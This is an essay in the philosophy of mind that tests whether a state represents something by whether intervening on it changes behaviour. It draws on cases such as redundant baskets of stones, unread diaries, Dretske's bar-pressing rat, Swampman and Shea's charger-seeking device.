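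Ward sketches two replies. The first is that the purpose of an explanation determines which differences matter, and most researchers have no reason to treat release at different junctions as different behaviours. She admits that the same neuron could then be a representation in one study and not in another. The second reply counts behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. Ward worries that this could become circular, because it may use that system's responses both to count behaviours and to decide whether the state can be decoupled from those behaviours. She doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and points out that accounts based on decoupling from stimuli have it too, since an object seen from a millimetre further away could count as a new stimulus.

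### Switches, dials and volume knobs

Ward's definition also requires the state's contribution to be specific, an idea she takes from the philosopher James Woodward. On her explanation, a contribution is specific, roughly, if someone who adjusted the state in small, precise steps would adjust the outcome just as precisely. This suggests a simpler way to repair the bare criterion, by requiring that a state finely control behaviour instead of merely affecting it.

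Griffiths and colleagues proposed in 2015 to measure causal specificity as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect:

I(do(S); B) = H(B) − H(B | do(S))

H(B) is our uncertainty, in bits, about the behaviour before we know which setting the experimenter chose. H(B | do(S)) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the setting.

Suppose she sets a heater's power switch to on half the time and off half the time, and the heater always runs when the switch is on and never when it is off. Before we know the setting, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether the heater is running, and afterwards we have none. The switch therefore carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that any two-way switch can carry. A dial with eight equally likely settings, each with its own heat output, carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the eight settings produced only four different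 outputs, each from two settings, the dial would carry 2 bits.

The figure also depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting. If she turned the switch on only one time in ten, it would carry about 0.47 bits. Comparisons between mediators therefore need a convention, such as using every setting equally often.

This measure separates dials from switches, but it doesn't separate representations from other mediators. A volume knob with eight settings and eight levels of loudness carries 3 bits, and few people would say that it represents anything. A heart that an experimenter could set to eight different rates, each moving a different amount of blood, would also carry 3 bits. A flashing yellow light at a road junction is either on or off, so it carries at most 1 bit. Yet Ward uses it as an everyday example of a directive representation, because drivers can respond to it by slowing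 down, listening for other cars or holding a foot over the brake. A threshold that excludes the firing pin would have to be above 1 bit, so it would also exclude the light.

Ward uses specificity for a narrower purpose. Some states of the cerebellum help a person keep their balance. Nobody can throw a ball well without balance, but those states don't represent throwing, because they contribute to every kind of action. Changing one of them might spoil a throw, but it wouldn't adjust the throw in a precise, chosen way. A heater's power switch has a similar role when a separate dial sets the temperature. The dial works only when the switch is on, but the switch can't select one temperature over another.

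Decoupling from behaviour does more to exclude the volume knob, because the knob changes the loudness only by changing how much the amplifier boosts the signal. By contrast, a dial might set the target temperature of a house that has both a gas boiler and a heat pump, where the controller uses whichever is cheaper that day.

| Mediator | Settings | Most it can carry about the outcome | Several ways to the same outcome? |
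|---|---|---|---|
| Firing pin | 2 | 1 bit | No |
| Heater's power switch | 2 | 1 bit | No |
| Volume knob | 8 | 3 bits | No |
| Flashing yellow light | 2 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Target-temperature dial | 8 | 3 bits | Yes |

The target-temperature dial does well on both measures, and it is natural to say that its position represents how warm the house should be.

But fog at the same road junction would also do well on both measures. Drivers take more care as it thickens, whether by slowing down, listening or holding a foot over the brake. Yet fog doesn't represent an instruction to take care. Ward can't exclude it just because it lies outside the drivers, since the yellow light does too. She mentions a variant of her account for philosophers who explain representation by function, in which a directive state must have the function of bringing about its outcome. The light has that function because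 traffic engineers put it there to make drivers careful, whereas the fog has no such function. An experimenter who switched the light on and off, or thickened and cleared the fog, would learn how each affects drivers, but not that only the light is there for that purpose.

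## Backup copies and unread diaries: representations that change nothing

The firing pin and the heart suggest that a state can affect behaviour without representing anything. The opposite objection is that some states represent things but fail the bare criterion because they don't affect behaviour. A state can have no effect when other states do the same job, or when nothing uses it.

### Three baskets and a majority rule

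Suppose the shepherd has miscounted too often and now keeps the same count in three baskets instead of one. In the evening he goes on searching if at least two baskets hold stones.

One sheep is still out, and there is one stone in each of the three baskets. Emptying any one basket leaves stones in the other two, so he still searches. When all the sheep are in and all the baskets are empty, adding a stone to one basket doesn't make him search. As long as the baskets match, changing any one of them doesn't change what he does.

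Pearl's patient was an easier case, because his aspirin made a difference once he was taking the drug. Here, no change in the number of sheep will reveal the left basket's influence. The experimenter has to change another basket as well.

Direct and indirect effects don't reveal it either. Leaving the bleating aside, the change from no sheep out to one sheep out has a total effect of 1 on his searching. If the left basket stays empty while the other two get their stones, he still searches, so the direct effect that bypasses the left basket is also 1. If only the left basket gets a stone, he doesn't search, so the indirect effect through it is 0. The figures are the same for the other two baskets. The sheep's whole influence therefore seems to bypass each basket, although it can only pass through the baskets.

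The shepherd keeps three baskets because any one may be wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of evenings, independently of the others, at least two are wrong on only 2.8%. When he forgets to put a stone in the left basket, we would naturally say that the left basket is wrong about the sheep and the other two are right. That makes sense only if each basket represents the sheep by itself, which counts against a defender of the bare criterion who says that only the three together do.

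These mistakes also give each basket some influence. The left basket determines what the shepherd does whenever the other two disagree, which happens on 18% of evenings. That would fall to about 2% if each basket were wrong on only 1% of evenings, and to zero if they were never wrong. It would be strange if the baskets stopped being representations because the shepherd had stopped making mistakes.

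### Changing several baskets at once

One way to repair the test is to intervene on several states at once. If a sheep is out and someone empties any two baskets, the shepherd stops searching, so each pair of baskets passes the test.

This repair needs a restriction, because emptying two baskets and painting the gate would also make him stop. We can require that no smaller part of the set would have been enough, which leaves out the gate. A single basket can then count as a representation because it belongs to at least one such pair.

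Backup copies are hard to find because there can be so many combinations of parts to test. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and an experimenter may not know how many copies to look for. If changing one part alone has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the part represents nothing. For example, when an animal recovers a skill after researchers inactivate part of its brain, this may be because another part can do the same job.

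### Would it matter if another basket were empty?

The other repair is to ask whether a single state would matter under some contingency. Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern used this idea to define when one event actually caused another. *Causes and Explanations* describes two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down, but fire B would have burned it down anyway. Most people would say that fire A caused the damage, even though the damage doesn't depend on fire A in the ordinary sense. The damage does depend on fire A under the contingency that nobody started fire B.

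Their definition applies to particular events, such as the presence of a stone in the left basket tonight. The bare criterion applies to variables, because it concerns whether S can influence B at all. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate a 2001 version of the definition. Roughly, an event C is an actual cause of an outcome E if it meets three conditions:

1. C and E both happened.
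2. We can divide the variables into those on the path from C to E and those off it, and find a setting of the off-path variables for which two things hold. Without C, E would not happen. With C, E would still happen, even if we put any of the variables on the path back to their actual values.
3. C contains nothing superfluous.

On an evening when a sheep is out, all three baskets hold a stone and the shepherd searches. To test whether the left stone is a cause, we can empty the right basket and leave the middle one as it is, since neither is on the path from the left stone to the search. He then searches if the left stone is there, because two baskets hold stones, but not if it is removed, because only one does. A single stone has no superfluous part, so the left stone is a cause of his searching. By the same reasoning, so is the stone in each of the other baskets.

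Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of off-path variables that must change before the outcome depends on C. For the left stone, k is 1, so its degree is 1/2. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

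The shepherd could have chosen a different rule for his three baskets:

| He searches if stones are in | Responsibility of each stone for his searching, with one sheep out | Responsibility of each empty basket for his stopping, with no sheep out |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basket | 1/3 | 1 |
| At least two baskets | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three baskets | 1 | 1/3 |

A degree of 1 means that changing one basket is enough to change what he does. Under the first and last rules, the degree is 1 on one kind of evening, so each basket meets the bare criterion. The majority rule is the only one that hides each basket's influence on both kinds of evening, because changing a single basket has no effect on either.

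A basket's degree shows how much backup it has, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check that a system can survive the failure of its parts. A degree of 1/2 doesn't mean that the basket is half a representation, or that it has a 1/2 probability of mattering. If the shepherd has two baskets but reads only one, an experimenter who doesn't know which might give each an expected degree of 1/2, but the true degrees are 1 and 0.

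Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But this is not evidence that it identifies representations. If a gun fired whenever at least two of its three firing pins struck, each pin would also have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when all three struck, although the pins represent nothing.

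### A spare basket in the barn

Some backup copies do nothing unless the original fails. Suppose the shepherd reads one basket at the gate and keeps a matching spare in the barn, which he checks only if the main one has fallen over. Tonight the main basket is upright and holds a stone, so he searches without going to the barn.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, but his throw still wasn't a cause. Their definition gives the right answer because, for his throw to count as a cause, the bottle must still shatter when variables on the path from his throw are put back to their actual values. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, so if Suzy doesn't throw and we keep his rock from hitting, the bottle stays whole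 even though he threw.

The spare basket fails in the same way. If the main basket had fallen over, the shepherd's search would have depended on the stone in the spare. But he did not actually see that stone, and if the main basket had fallen over and he still hadn't seen it, he wouldn't have searched. The stone in the spare is therefore not a cause of tonight's search.

This result depends on the model having a variable for whether he sees the stone in the spare. Without that variable, the stone becomes a cause with a degree of 1/2. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model, and think this is useful because people can then argue about which model is better. The more detailed model is clearly better here, since he never went to the barn.

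Actual causation therefore helps with the three baskets but not with the spare basket. Yet the spare seems to represent the sheep just as the main basket does, and it would misrepresent them if a child took out a stone. If so, a representation doesn't have to influence behaviour, though it may still need the capacity to do so.

### An unread diary

The shepherd would at least check the spare in an emergency. Suppose instead that a woman writes in her diary that it rained on Tuesday, locks the diary in a drawer and never opens it again. The entry is false if Tuesday was dry, but replacing "rained" with "snowed" would not change anything she does.

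One reply is that the diary is no longer part of her mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four conditions that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 for stored information to be part of someone's cognitive apparatus. Their example is Otto, who uses a notebook in place of his memory. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get the information easily, he automatically accepts what he reads, and the information is there because he accepted it in the past. The last condition is the only one the diary clearly meets.

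That is a good reason to deny that the entry is one of her memories, but not to deny that it is about Tuesday. Dretske would agree, since he thinks a causally inert representation is still a representation. A defender of the test could answer that the entry gets its meaning from the woman who wrote it, so we may learn little from it about states in her head.

A belief avoids this problem. Suppose she learned at school that Henry I of England died in 1135, but nobody ever asks her about it and it never affects her decisions. She still seems to believe it, and she would be mistaken if he had died in 1136.

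Some philosophers argue that beliefs can have even less influence than this. Wimmer (2021) argues in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition* that a person can believe something without being disposed to treat it as true in their reasoning, though he says that many philosophers disagree. Schiller argues in *Phenomenal Dispositions* that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge that it is so.

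Desires provide further examples, because people often want things they can't bring about. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, imagines a man whose friend has a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. For his friend's sake, the man may strongly want the theory to be true, although he can't make it true. Milligan argues that the man can have this desire without any disposition to act, even out of frustration. But we would normally expect him to congratulate his friend if the theory proved right. If he wouldn't do so without the desire, removing it would still change his behaviour.

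### Beliefs about the weather

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that have sensations, beliefs and desires, and care a great deal about the weather, but have no disposition to behave in any way. One of them may believe that rain is coming and hope that it will stay dry. Because the creature never acts, an experimenter who changed this belief would see no change in its behaviour.

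In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the story shows that wanting is not, at its core, a disposition to act. Strawson thinks wanting is more closely connected to pleasure and displeasure, but Roughley argues that a creature can want things without feeling those either. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" feel neither, yet they still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. He thinks they must still be able to have beliefs, because a creature can't want something to be the case without some idea of what it is for things to be the case.

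The weakness of these stories is that they stipulate that the creatures have beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions to behave will deny that the stories are possible. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes such a definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. By this definition, a Weather Watcher has no beliefs about rain. The philosopher Rowland Stout still defends the general view that being in a state of mind is being disposed to behave in a certain way, though he says most philosophers think it is obviously false.

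### With enough "ifs"

A defender of the test can also appeal to dispositions and still accept that idle beliefs exist. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble even if it never dissolves. Similarly, the woman's belief about Henry I would affect her answer if someone asked about him, and the diary entry would affect what she said about Tuesday if she reread it. The bare criterion could therefore require only that changing the state would change behaviour under some condition.

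This covers the three baskets, the spare basket, the diary and the belief about Henry I. But we haven't said which conditions are allowed. Milligan points out that, without limits on the conditions, he is disposed to create universes, since he would create them if he became a deity with the power and the aim to do so.

Almost any state then qualifies as a representation. Suppose the shepherd decided to search only when he had an even number of freckles on his arm. Adding a freckle would change what he did. The colour of a neuron would also qualify, because an engineer could install a device that detected the colour and moved the person's arm in response.

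Milligan follows Strawson in holding that the conditions for a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without this limit, a pile of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone arranged it into a person like him. The limit also prevents us from defending the test by saying what a Weather Watcher would do if we turned it into an agent. A paralysed person, by contrast, is still an agent according to Milligan, and still has dispositions to act even though they can't carry them out.

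But Strawson's limit doesn't exclude the freckles, because the shepherd is already an agent. Milligan thinks we need a further limit on changes within an agent, but that ruling out every such change would be excessive. Even his own disposition to applaud requires him to notice that the opera has ended.

Strawson faces a similar question elsewhere in his book, when he defines a mental being as one whose current structure makes it capable of experience, given something like appropriate stimulation. He acknowledges the question "Capable given what?" and answers that the being must already have all the equipment it needs. We could likewise require that the equipment for using a representation already be in place. The woman can read and has the diary in a drawer, but nothing yet connects the neuron's colour to her arm.

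The freckles are harder to exclude in this way, because the shepherd can already count them and only has to decide to use the result. It is also unclear what to say if the woman loses the key to the drawer. She may no longer have the equipment to use the diary, but the entry still seems to be about Tuesday.

Another option is to consider only fairly normal conditions. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition of actual causation that takes normality and typicality into account. A similar change to the bare criterion could include cases where someone rereads a diary but exclude cases where someone adopts a rule about freckles. But then whether her entry represents Tuesday would depend on how normal it is for people to reread their diaries, which seems irrelevant.

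### Movement, report or any later inner state

Some idle states seem less idle if "behaviour" includes more than visible movement. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat. They sometimes admit to being in pain, but always in a pleasant voice. If an experimenter relieved a super-spartan's pain, his answer to "Does it hurt?" would change even if his movements did not.

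Putnam then imagines "super-super-spartans" who no longer admit to pain. Relieving their pain would not change their movements or reports, but it would change what they privately thought and felt.

He was arguing against logical behaviourism, which in its strongest form holds that all talk about the mind can be translated into talk about actual or possible behaviour. He compared pain to a disease such as polio. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms but came to regard it as their cause, so a patient could have the disease without the usual symptoms. Similarly, pain normally causes wincing and screaming but can exist without them. Philosophers disagree about whether pain represents anything, but the same point applies to a spy who successfully hides what she knows.

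Reports and other actions can also conflict. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they weren't. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that such people have the belief or that they lack it. An inner state that affects only what such a person says meets the bare criterion if reports count as behaviour, but not if only other actions count.

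The broadest definition of behaviour includes any later inner state. A Weather Watcher's belief that rain is coming can then pass the test, because changing the belief changes whether the creature is surprised when the rain arrives. Even a disaffected Weather Watcher would note something different about a wet day if it wanted rain instead of sunshine.

| State | Affects movement? | Affects reports? | Affects later inner states? |
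|---|---|---|---|
| A super-spartan's pain | No | Yes | Yes |
| A super-super-spartan's pain | No | No | Yes |
| A Weather Watcher's belief about rain | No | No | Yes |
| A disaffected Weather Watcher's desire for sunshine | No | No | Yes |
| An entry in an unread diary | No | No | No |

Counting every later inner state would make the problem of the heart and the firing pin much worse, because nearly everything in a living body affects something else in it. Body temperature affects how fast neurons work, and blood vessels affect how much oxygen they get. Counting only effects on other mental states, such as surprise or expectation, would use representation to explain representation, since a Weather Watcher that expects rain already represents the weather. The bare criterion was supposed to avoid this circularity.

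## The soprano and the accidental map: does what a state is about make a difference?

An unread diary entry means something but doesn't affect what its owner does. Meaningful words can also have effects that don't depend on their meaning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but their meaning "is irrelevant to their having this effect", as quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*.

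An experiment could confirm that the soprano's pitch makes a difference to whether the glass shatters and the meaning of her words doesn't. If she sings "break" and then "spare" at the same pitch and loudness, the glass shatters both times. If she sings either word an octave lower, the glass survives.

Interventions on needles, stones and metal strips are like changing the soprano's pitch, because they act only on vehicles. To test whether content matters, an experimenter would have to change it and leave the vehicle alone. Suppose that a state's content depends partly on the system's past. Then two systems could have the same vehicle S and the same wiring W but different contents, k and k′. Given the same input, they would behave the same way:

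P(B | do(S = s), W = w, content k) = P(B | do(S = s), W = w, content k′)

Content therefore seems to make no causal difference. Dretske illustrated the worry in 1990, in a passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes. If a brick breaks a window, it doesn't matter that the brick was made in Hoboken, and it may matter just as little that the states behind our actions are beliefs and desires. He didn't accept this conclusion, and had written a year earlier that we can reject any theory of meaning that makes meaning causally irrelevant.

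### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's answer begins with a definition of behaviour. Lockery and Stich (1989) explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* that he counts a movement as part of an animal's behaviour only if its main cause is inside the animal. If someone lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat hasn't done anything. Dretske identifies behaviour with the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M.

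There are then two ways to ask why the behaviour happened. One asks what set the process off, which is its triggering cause. The other asks why the system is arranged so that C causes M and not some other movement, which is its structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, uses the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. (A triggering cause is an event, so it should not be confused with the triggers that Ward contrasts with representations, which are states.)

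Lockery and Stich describe a house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The triggering explanation is that the heat bent the strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This doesn't explain why someone connected the thermostat to the door. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

Dretske thinks meaning helps to explain behaviour through the structuring cause. An engineer connects the strip to a heater because its bend indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps to explain why it controls the heater. But the engineer already has beliefs and goals, and Dretske wants to explain where those get their meaning. So he needs a case in which a state gains control of behaviour because of what it indicates, without anyone having thought about what it indicates. His main example is learning.

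### A rat learns to press a bar

Suppose a rat is in a cage with a light and a bar. Pressing the bar delivers food only when the light is on.

1. Before training, some state C in the rat's brain is active when the light is on. C indicates the light but has no influence on pressing.
2. The rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives.
3. After enough repetitions, C starts to cause pressing. States that respond to things unrelated to the food, such as noises in the corridor, do not.
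4. C now causes pressing because it indicated the light during training. On Dretske's account, it thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. A state with the function of indicating something represents it, so C now represents the light.

Some invented figures show why indication matters in the third step. Suppose the light is on half the time and the rat presses equally often in the light and the dark. C may match the light perfectly, match it 90% of the time, or switch on and off at random:

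| How often C matches the light | Presses that earn food when C is active | Presses that earn food when C is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% (random) | 50% | 50% |

In the first two cases, pressing pays much better when C is active, so a rat that learns from reward will come to press when C is active. In the last case, C makes no difference to the reward, so the rat has nothing to learn from it. The middle case shows that learning doesn't need the perfect match that Dretske's strict notion of indication requires.

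Interventions can therefore test Dretske's claim, but the experimenter has to make them during training. If she makes C fire at random throughout training, she changes what C indicates, and the rat doesn't learn to press when C fires. If she makes C fire in the dark after normal training, the rat presses and gets nothing. Dretske can say that C misrepresented the light as being on.

The bare criterion requires this second experiment, and here it gives the same result as Dretske's account. On both, C represents the light only after training, when setting C begins to affect pressing. The results differ if a surgeon who doesn't know what C responds to connects it to the muscles that press the bar. Setting C then affects pressing just as it would after training, but what C indicated is not the reason it has this role.

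### Does content explain this press?

Dretske's account explains how the rat came to press the bar when it sees the light. Many critics said this was the wrong thing to explain. They wanted to know whether what C represents makes a difference when the rat presses the bar this afternoon. By then the wiring is in place, and the surgeon's rat would press just as promptly.

Dretske can reply that "why did the rat press?" has two meanings. If the question is why the paw moved at three o'clock, the answer is that the light came on and nerves carried signals to the muscles. If the question is why the light makes this rat press the bar rather than groom itself, the answer has to mention the training. He can add that people who ask about behaviour often want the second answer. But he then has to give up the idea that content helps cause each separate movement.

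Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that content doesn't explain the wiring either. C gets the function of indicating the light only when it already causes pressing, so that function cannot explain why it came to cause pressing. C came to cause pressing because it had indicated the light in the past. If we replace "C represents the light" with Dretske's own account of what that means, we get the odd explanation that C causes pressing because its indicating the light led it to cause some movement.

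One response is that content points to the real cause without being it. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why we wouldn't just mention what C used to indicate. A fairly good answer is that we seldom know the details of how an animal learned something. Saying that C represents the light is a short way of saying that some such history exists, much as calling a machine part a brake tells us why it is there without telling us who designed it. But Ludwig is right that the cause is the fact about what C used to indicate, not the content.

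Ludwig also objects that a belief isn't tied to one movement. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back, hit you or plan your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want. If a state gets its content by coming to cause one movement, that content cannot explain why it later causes a different one. Dretske could reply that learning gives the state a flexible role, but Ludwig doubts that simple reward could do this. Reward depends on what reaches the animal's senses, while the role would have to fit the distant things the belief is about.

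This matters more for people than for rats. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account fits quite well with what neuroscientists knew about learning and gives animal psychologists a useful notion of representation, but is a poor model of human thought.

Even for the rat, the account may not settle what C represents. In Stich (1990), *Building Belief*, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. C then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing will produce food. It also indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich is confident that this last is not C's function, but he sees no way to choose among several of the others. He raises the same problem with a dog whose owner fumbles with the lock and beats the dog when he is drunk. The dog learns to hide when it hears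 the fumbling. As with the thermostat's strip, we know what the state does, which here is to make the dog hide, but we don't know whether it represents the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to comparing instruments with people. Dretske had compared a duke who stands up because the queen comes in to a thermostat that turns on a furnace because the room cools. Dutch has one word for the thermostat's cause (*oorzaak*) and another for the duke's reason (*reden*), and the paper takes this to show that English speakers mean two different things by "because". This is weak evidence, since a language can have separate words for two kinds of cause. But the objection does draw attention to two abilities the rat lacks, since the duke could tell us why he stood and could have decided to stay in his chair.

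### An accidental map of London

If content depends on history, something without the right history has no content, even if it is an exact copy of something that has content. Suppose someone spills ink on a sheet of paper, and the splashes happen to form a perfect street map of London. A visitor finds the sheet and uses it to walk from her hotel to the British Museum.

Any change we make to this sheet will affect her walk just as the same change to a printed map would. If we rub out a bridge, she crosses by the next one. If we move the museum two streets north on the paper, she ends up two streets too far north. The sheet therefore meets the bare criterion, as a printed map does.

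Changing London today would change neither the printed map nor the ink splashes. If London had had another bridge when the surveyors worked, the printed map would show it, but the ink splashes would be the same. Full mediation requires the world to affect the vehicle, so it could distinguish the two sheets only if the experimenter could vary the city before the survey.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the algorithms he thinks the brain uses, discussed such a map with a commenter on one of his online posts. The commenter held that the map clearly doesn't represent London. A random string of letters that happens to spell a person's name doesn't refer to that person, and a cloud that looks like someone isn't a picture of them. A map represents London because someone intended it to, just as a man giving directions can use his fist to represent a petrol station even though it looks nothing like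 one.

Byrnes thought there might be no real question here. A typical map corresponds to the city, was produced by a process that tends to make it correspond, and is useful for getting around. Everyone calls something with all three features a representation, and if it has only some of them, we can say which. He compared the question to whether viruses are alive, and suggested using one word for his notion of representation and another for the commenter's, which would leave them nothing to disagree about.

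The commenter replied that the accidental map isn't a borderline case like a virus. He compared it to cases where someone's justified belief is true by luck, as when they read the right time from a clock that stopped twelve hours ago. Most philosophers think that such a person doesn't know the time at all. He also denied that maps are typical representations. A coded diary represents things even if it is useful to nobody.

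Byrnes is right that the two of them would predict the same walk, but they may still treat the sheet differently. Someone who learns that the map is accidental should stop relying on any part they haven't checked, because its accuracy in one district is no reason to expect accuracy in the next. With a surveyed map, it is a reason. Byrnes can express this difference without the word "representation", by saying that the splashes lack the second of his three features. So the map's history matters, but this doesn't settle whether a map without that history represents London.

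The visitor complicates the example because she takes the splashes to be a map. Her intention might be enough to give them derived meaning, just as a shepherd who picks up the wrong basket of stones can still use it to count his sheep. A copy of the visitor herself is the harder case.

### A swamp-made copy of a person

Ludwig imagines a case in which you learn that someone, perhaps you, came into existence five minutes ago. He thinks we would still explain what this person did by citing their reasons. On Dretske's account, we couldn't, because the person has no history of learning.

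Philosophers usually discuss a more colourful version of this story, which Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, an exact physical copy of a living person. Suppose the copy is of our visitor. She walks out of the swamp, asks in good English for directions to the museum and talks about her wedding. Whichever neuron an experimenter stimulates, she will respond exactly as the original would.

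Ruth Millikan, whose work is the best-known source of teleosemantics, takes biological functions to be purposes and not just dispositions. A malformed heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, since hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. She holds that representations get their contents from functions of this kind. Swampman's brain has no ancestors, so on this view its states have no such functions and represent nothing.

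Millikan's theory can explain some new things, because even entirely new items can have functions defined by evolutionary history (Millikan 2021, *A Bet With Peacocke*). Suppose no honeybee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical. If one does so today, her dance still has the function of sending other bees off at 42.5 degrees to the direction of the sun. Bees evolved to follow a general rule that matches the angle of the dance to the direction of the nectar, and the rule covers this angle too. Swampman's thoughts lack functions because no such rule has any history in Swampman, not because the thoughts are new.

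Many people find it hard to believe that she has no thoughts about the museum as she walks towards it. But rejecting Millikan's account because the copy behaves like the original assumes that content depends only on how a system now behaves. That is close to what the bare criterion claims, so the story can't independently support it. Some of her states also look less like representations on closer inspection. When she sees a bus, the bus affects what she sees, but no wedding ever affected her, and what she seems to remember of hers would have been the same whatever the original had done that day.

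### Resemblance and success

Gerard O'Brien offers an account of content that doesn't require a history. He agrees with Dretske that content should help to explain behaviour, but thinks that Dretske misdescribed his own thermostat. Changes in air temperature cause changes in the thermostat's strip, and the strip's different bends correspond in an orderly way to different temperatures. O'Brien argues that the correspondence, rather than the causal link, explains how the strip controls the heater. If the air heated a strip that kept its shape, the heater would never respond. If the bends happened to match the temperature without the air causing them, the heater would still come on at the right times.

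O'Brien calls this correspondence second-order resemblance. The relations among the strip's bends mirror the relations among the temperatures, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground, even though a bent strip doesn't look like cold air. Resemblance alone isn't enough for representation. London resembles its map as much as the map resembles London, but it doesn't represent the map, and one new car resembles another without representing it. O'Brien therefore also requires that the vehicle change how a system is disposed to act towards the thing represented, or prompt thoughts in someone. He uses the same requirement to answer the objection that a pattern resembles everything with the same structure. The strip's bends might equally mirror the temperatures in an identical house next door, but the thermostat is connected to the heater in this house.

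On this account, the ink splashes represent London as soon as the visitor uses them to find her way. Swampman's inner states can also be representations from the start, provided that they resemble his surroundings and guide what he does there. The account may not determine whether a thermostat's state is about the temperature of the room or that of the strip, because the heater acts on both.

O'Brien's argument shows less than he claims. At any moment the bend alone determines whether the heater comes on, whether or not it matches the air temperature. The match explains why the heater comes on when the room needs heating. Similarly, the lines on the visitor's map of London might make her turn left at the second corner whether she is in London or Paris, but the turn would bring her to the museum only in London. So an experimenter can show that the relation between map and city matters by keeping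 the map fixed and changing the city, but she would have to record whether the visitor reached the museum, not just which way the visitor turned.

### A device that finds its charger

Nicholas Shea (2018) builds his account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* around this link between content and success. He says that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. A theory of content therefore has to say what counts as success for a system and how the system's internal workings help it succeed.

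For the first part, he uses what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce the outcome robustly, from different starting points or despite disturbances. There must also be a suitable history, in which producing the outcome was favoured by natural selection, reinforced by learning or helped the system to survive. (Deliberate design also counts, though Shea sets it aside because it relies on a designer's thoughts.)

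For the second part, he requires that internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world, which can be correlations or structural correspondences, like that between a map and a city. A state F carries exploitable correlational information about a condition G if, for a single underlying reason, P(G | F) is higher than P(G) throughout some region, or lower than P(G) throughout it. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and by coincidence the same shade on leaves is a sign of poison. Someone who learns to avoid green meat and then avoids green leaves will be right only by accident, because the reason for the first correlation doesn't extend to the second. An exploitable relation of either kind fixes content only when it helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.

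Shea's simplest example is a device that moves along a line until it reaches a charger. One internal state, r, varies with the device's position. Another, t, is set to the charger's position. The device calculates δ = t − r and moves until δ is zero. If the charger is at 10 metres and the device is at 4, δ is 6 and it moves forward. If someone pushes it to 13, δ is −3 and it moves back. Reaching the charger is a robust outcome, and doing so in the past has kept the device running, so it is also a task function. If a fault makes r 2 metres too low, the device stops at 12 metres, where r is 10, and misses the charger. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresented the device's position.

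This also gives Shea a reason to exclude the firing pin. The pin's movement matches the trigger's movement and the shot exactly, so the pin doesn't help to bring about any distant outcome in different ways under different conditions.

Shea then imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble an exact copy of the device. The copy immediately starts moving to the 10-metre point, but if a chance event changes t to 7, it will stop at 7 metres instead. Shea argues that nothing about the copy determines whether it has then failed to reach its goal or succeeded in reaching a new one. But if it has already been recharging at 10 metres for a while before the change, stopping at 7 metres is a failure, because reaching the 10-metre point is part of the reason it is still running.

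Shea makes the same argument with two creatures from the swamp. Catcher reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. If success were whatever a system robustly does, Misser would succeed each time it missed, and an occasional catch would be an error. A small internal change would turn Catcher into a successful Misser. He thinks a theory should allow for systems that robustly do the wrong thing, like a guided missile that always lands a kilometre north of its target.

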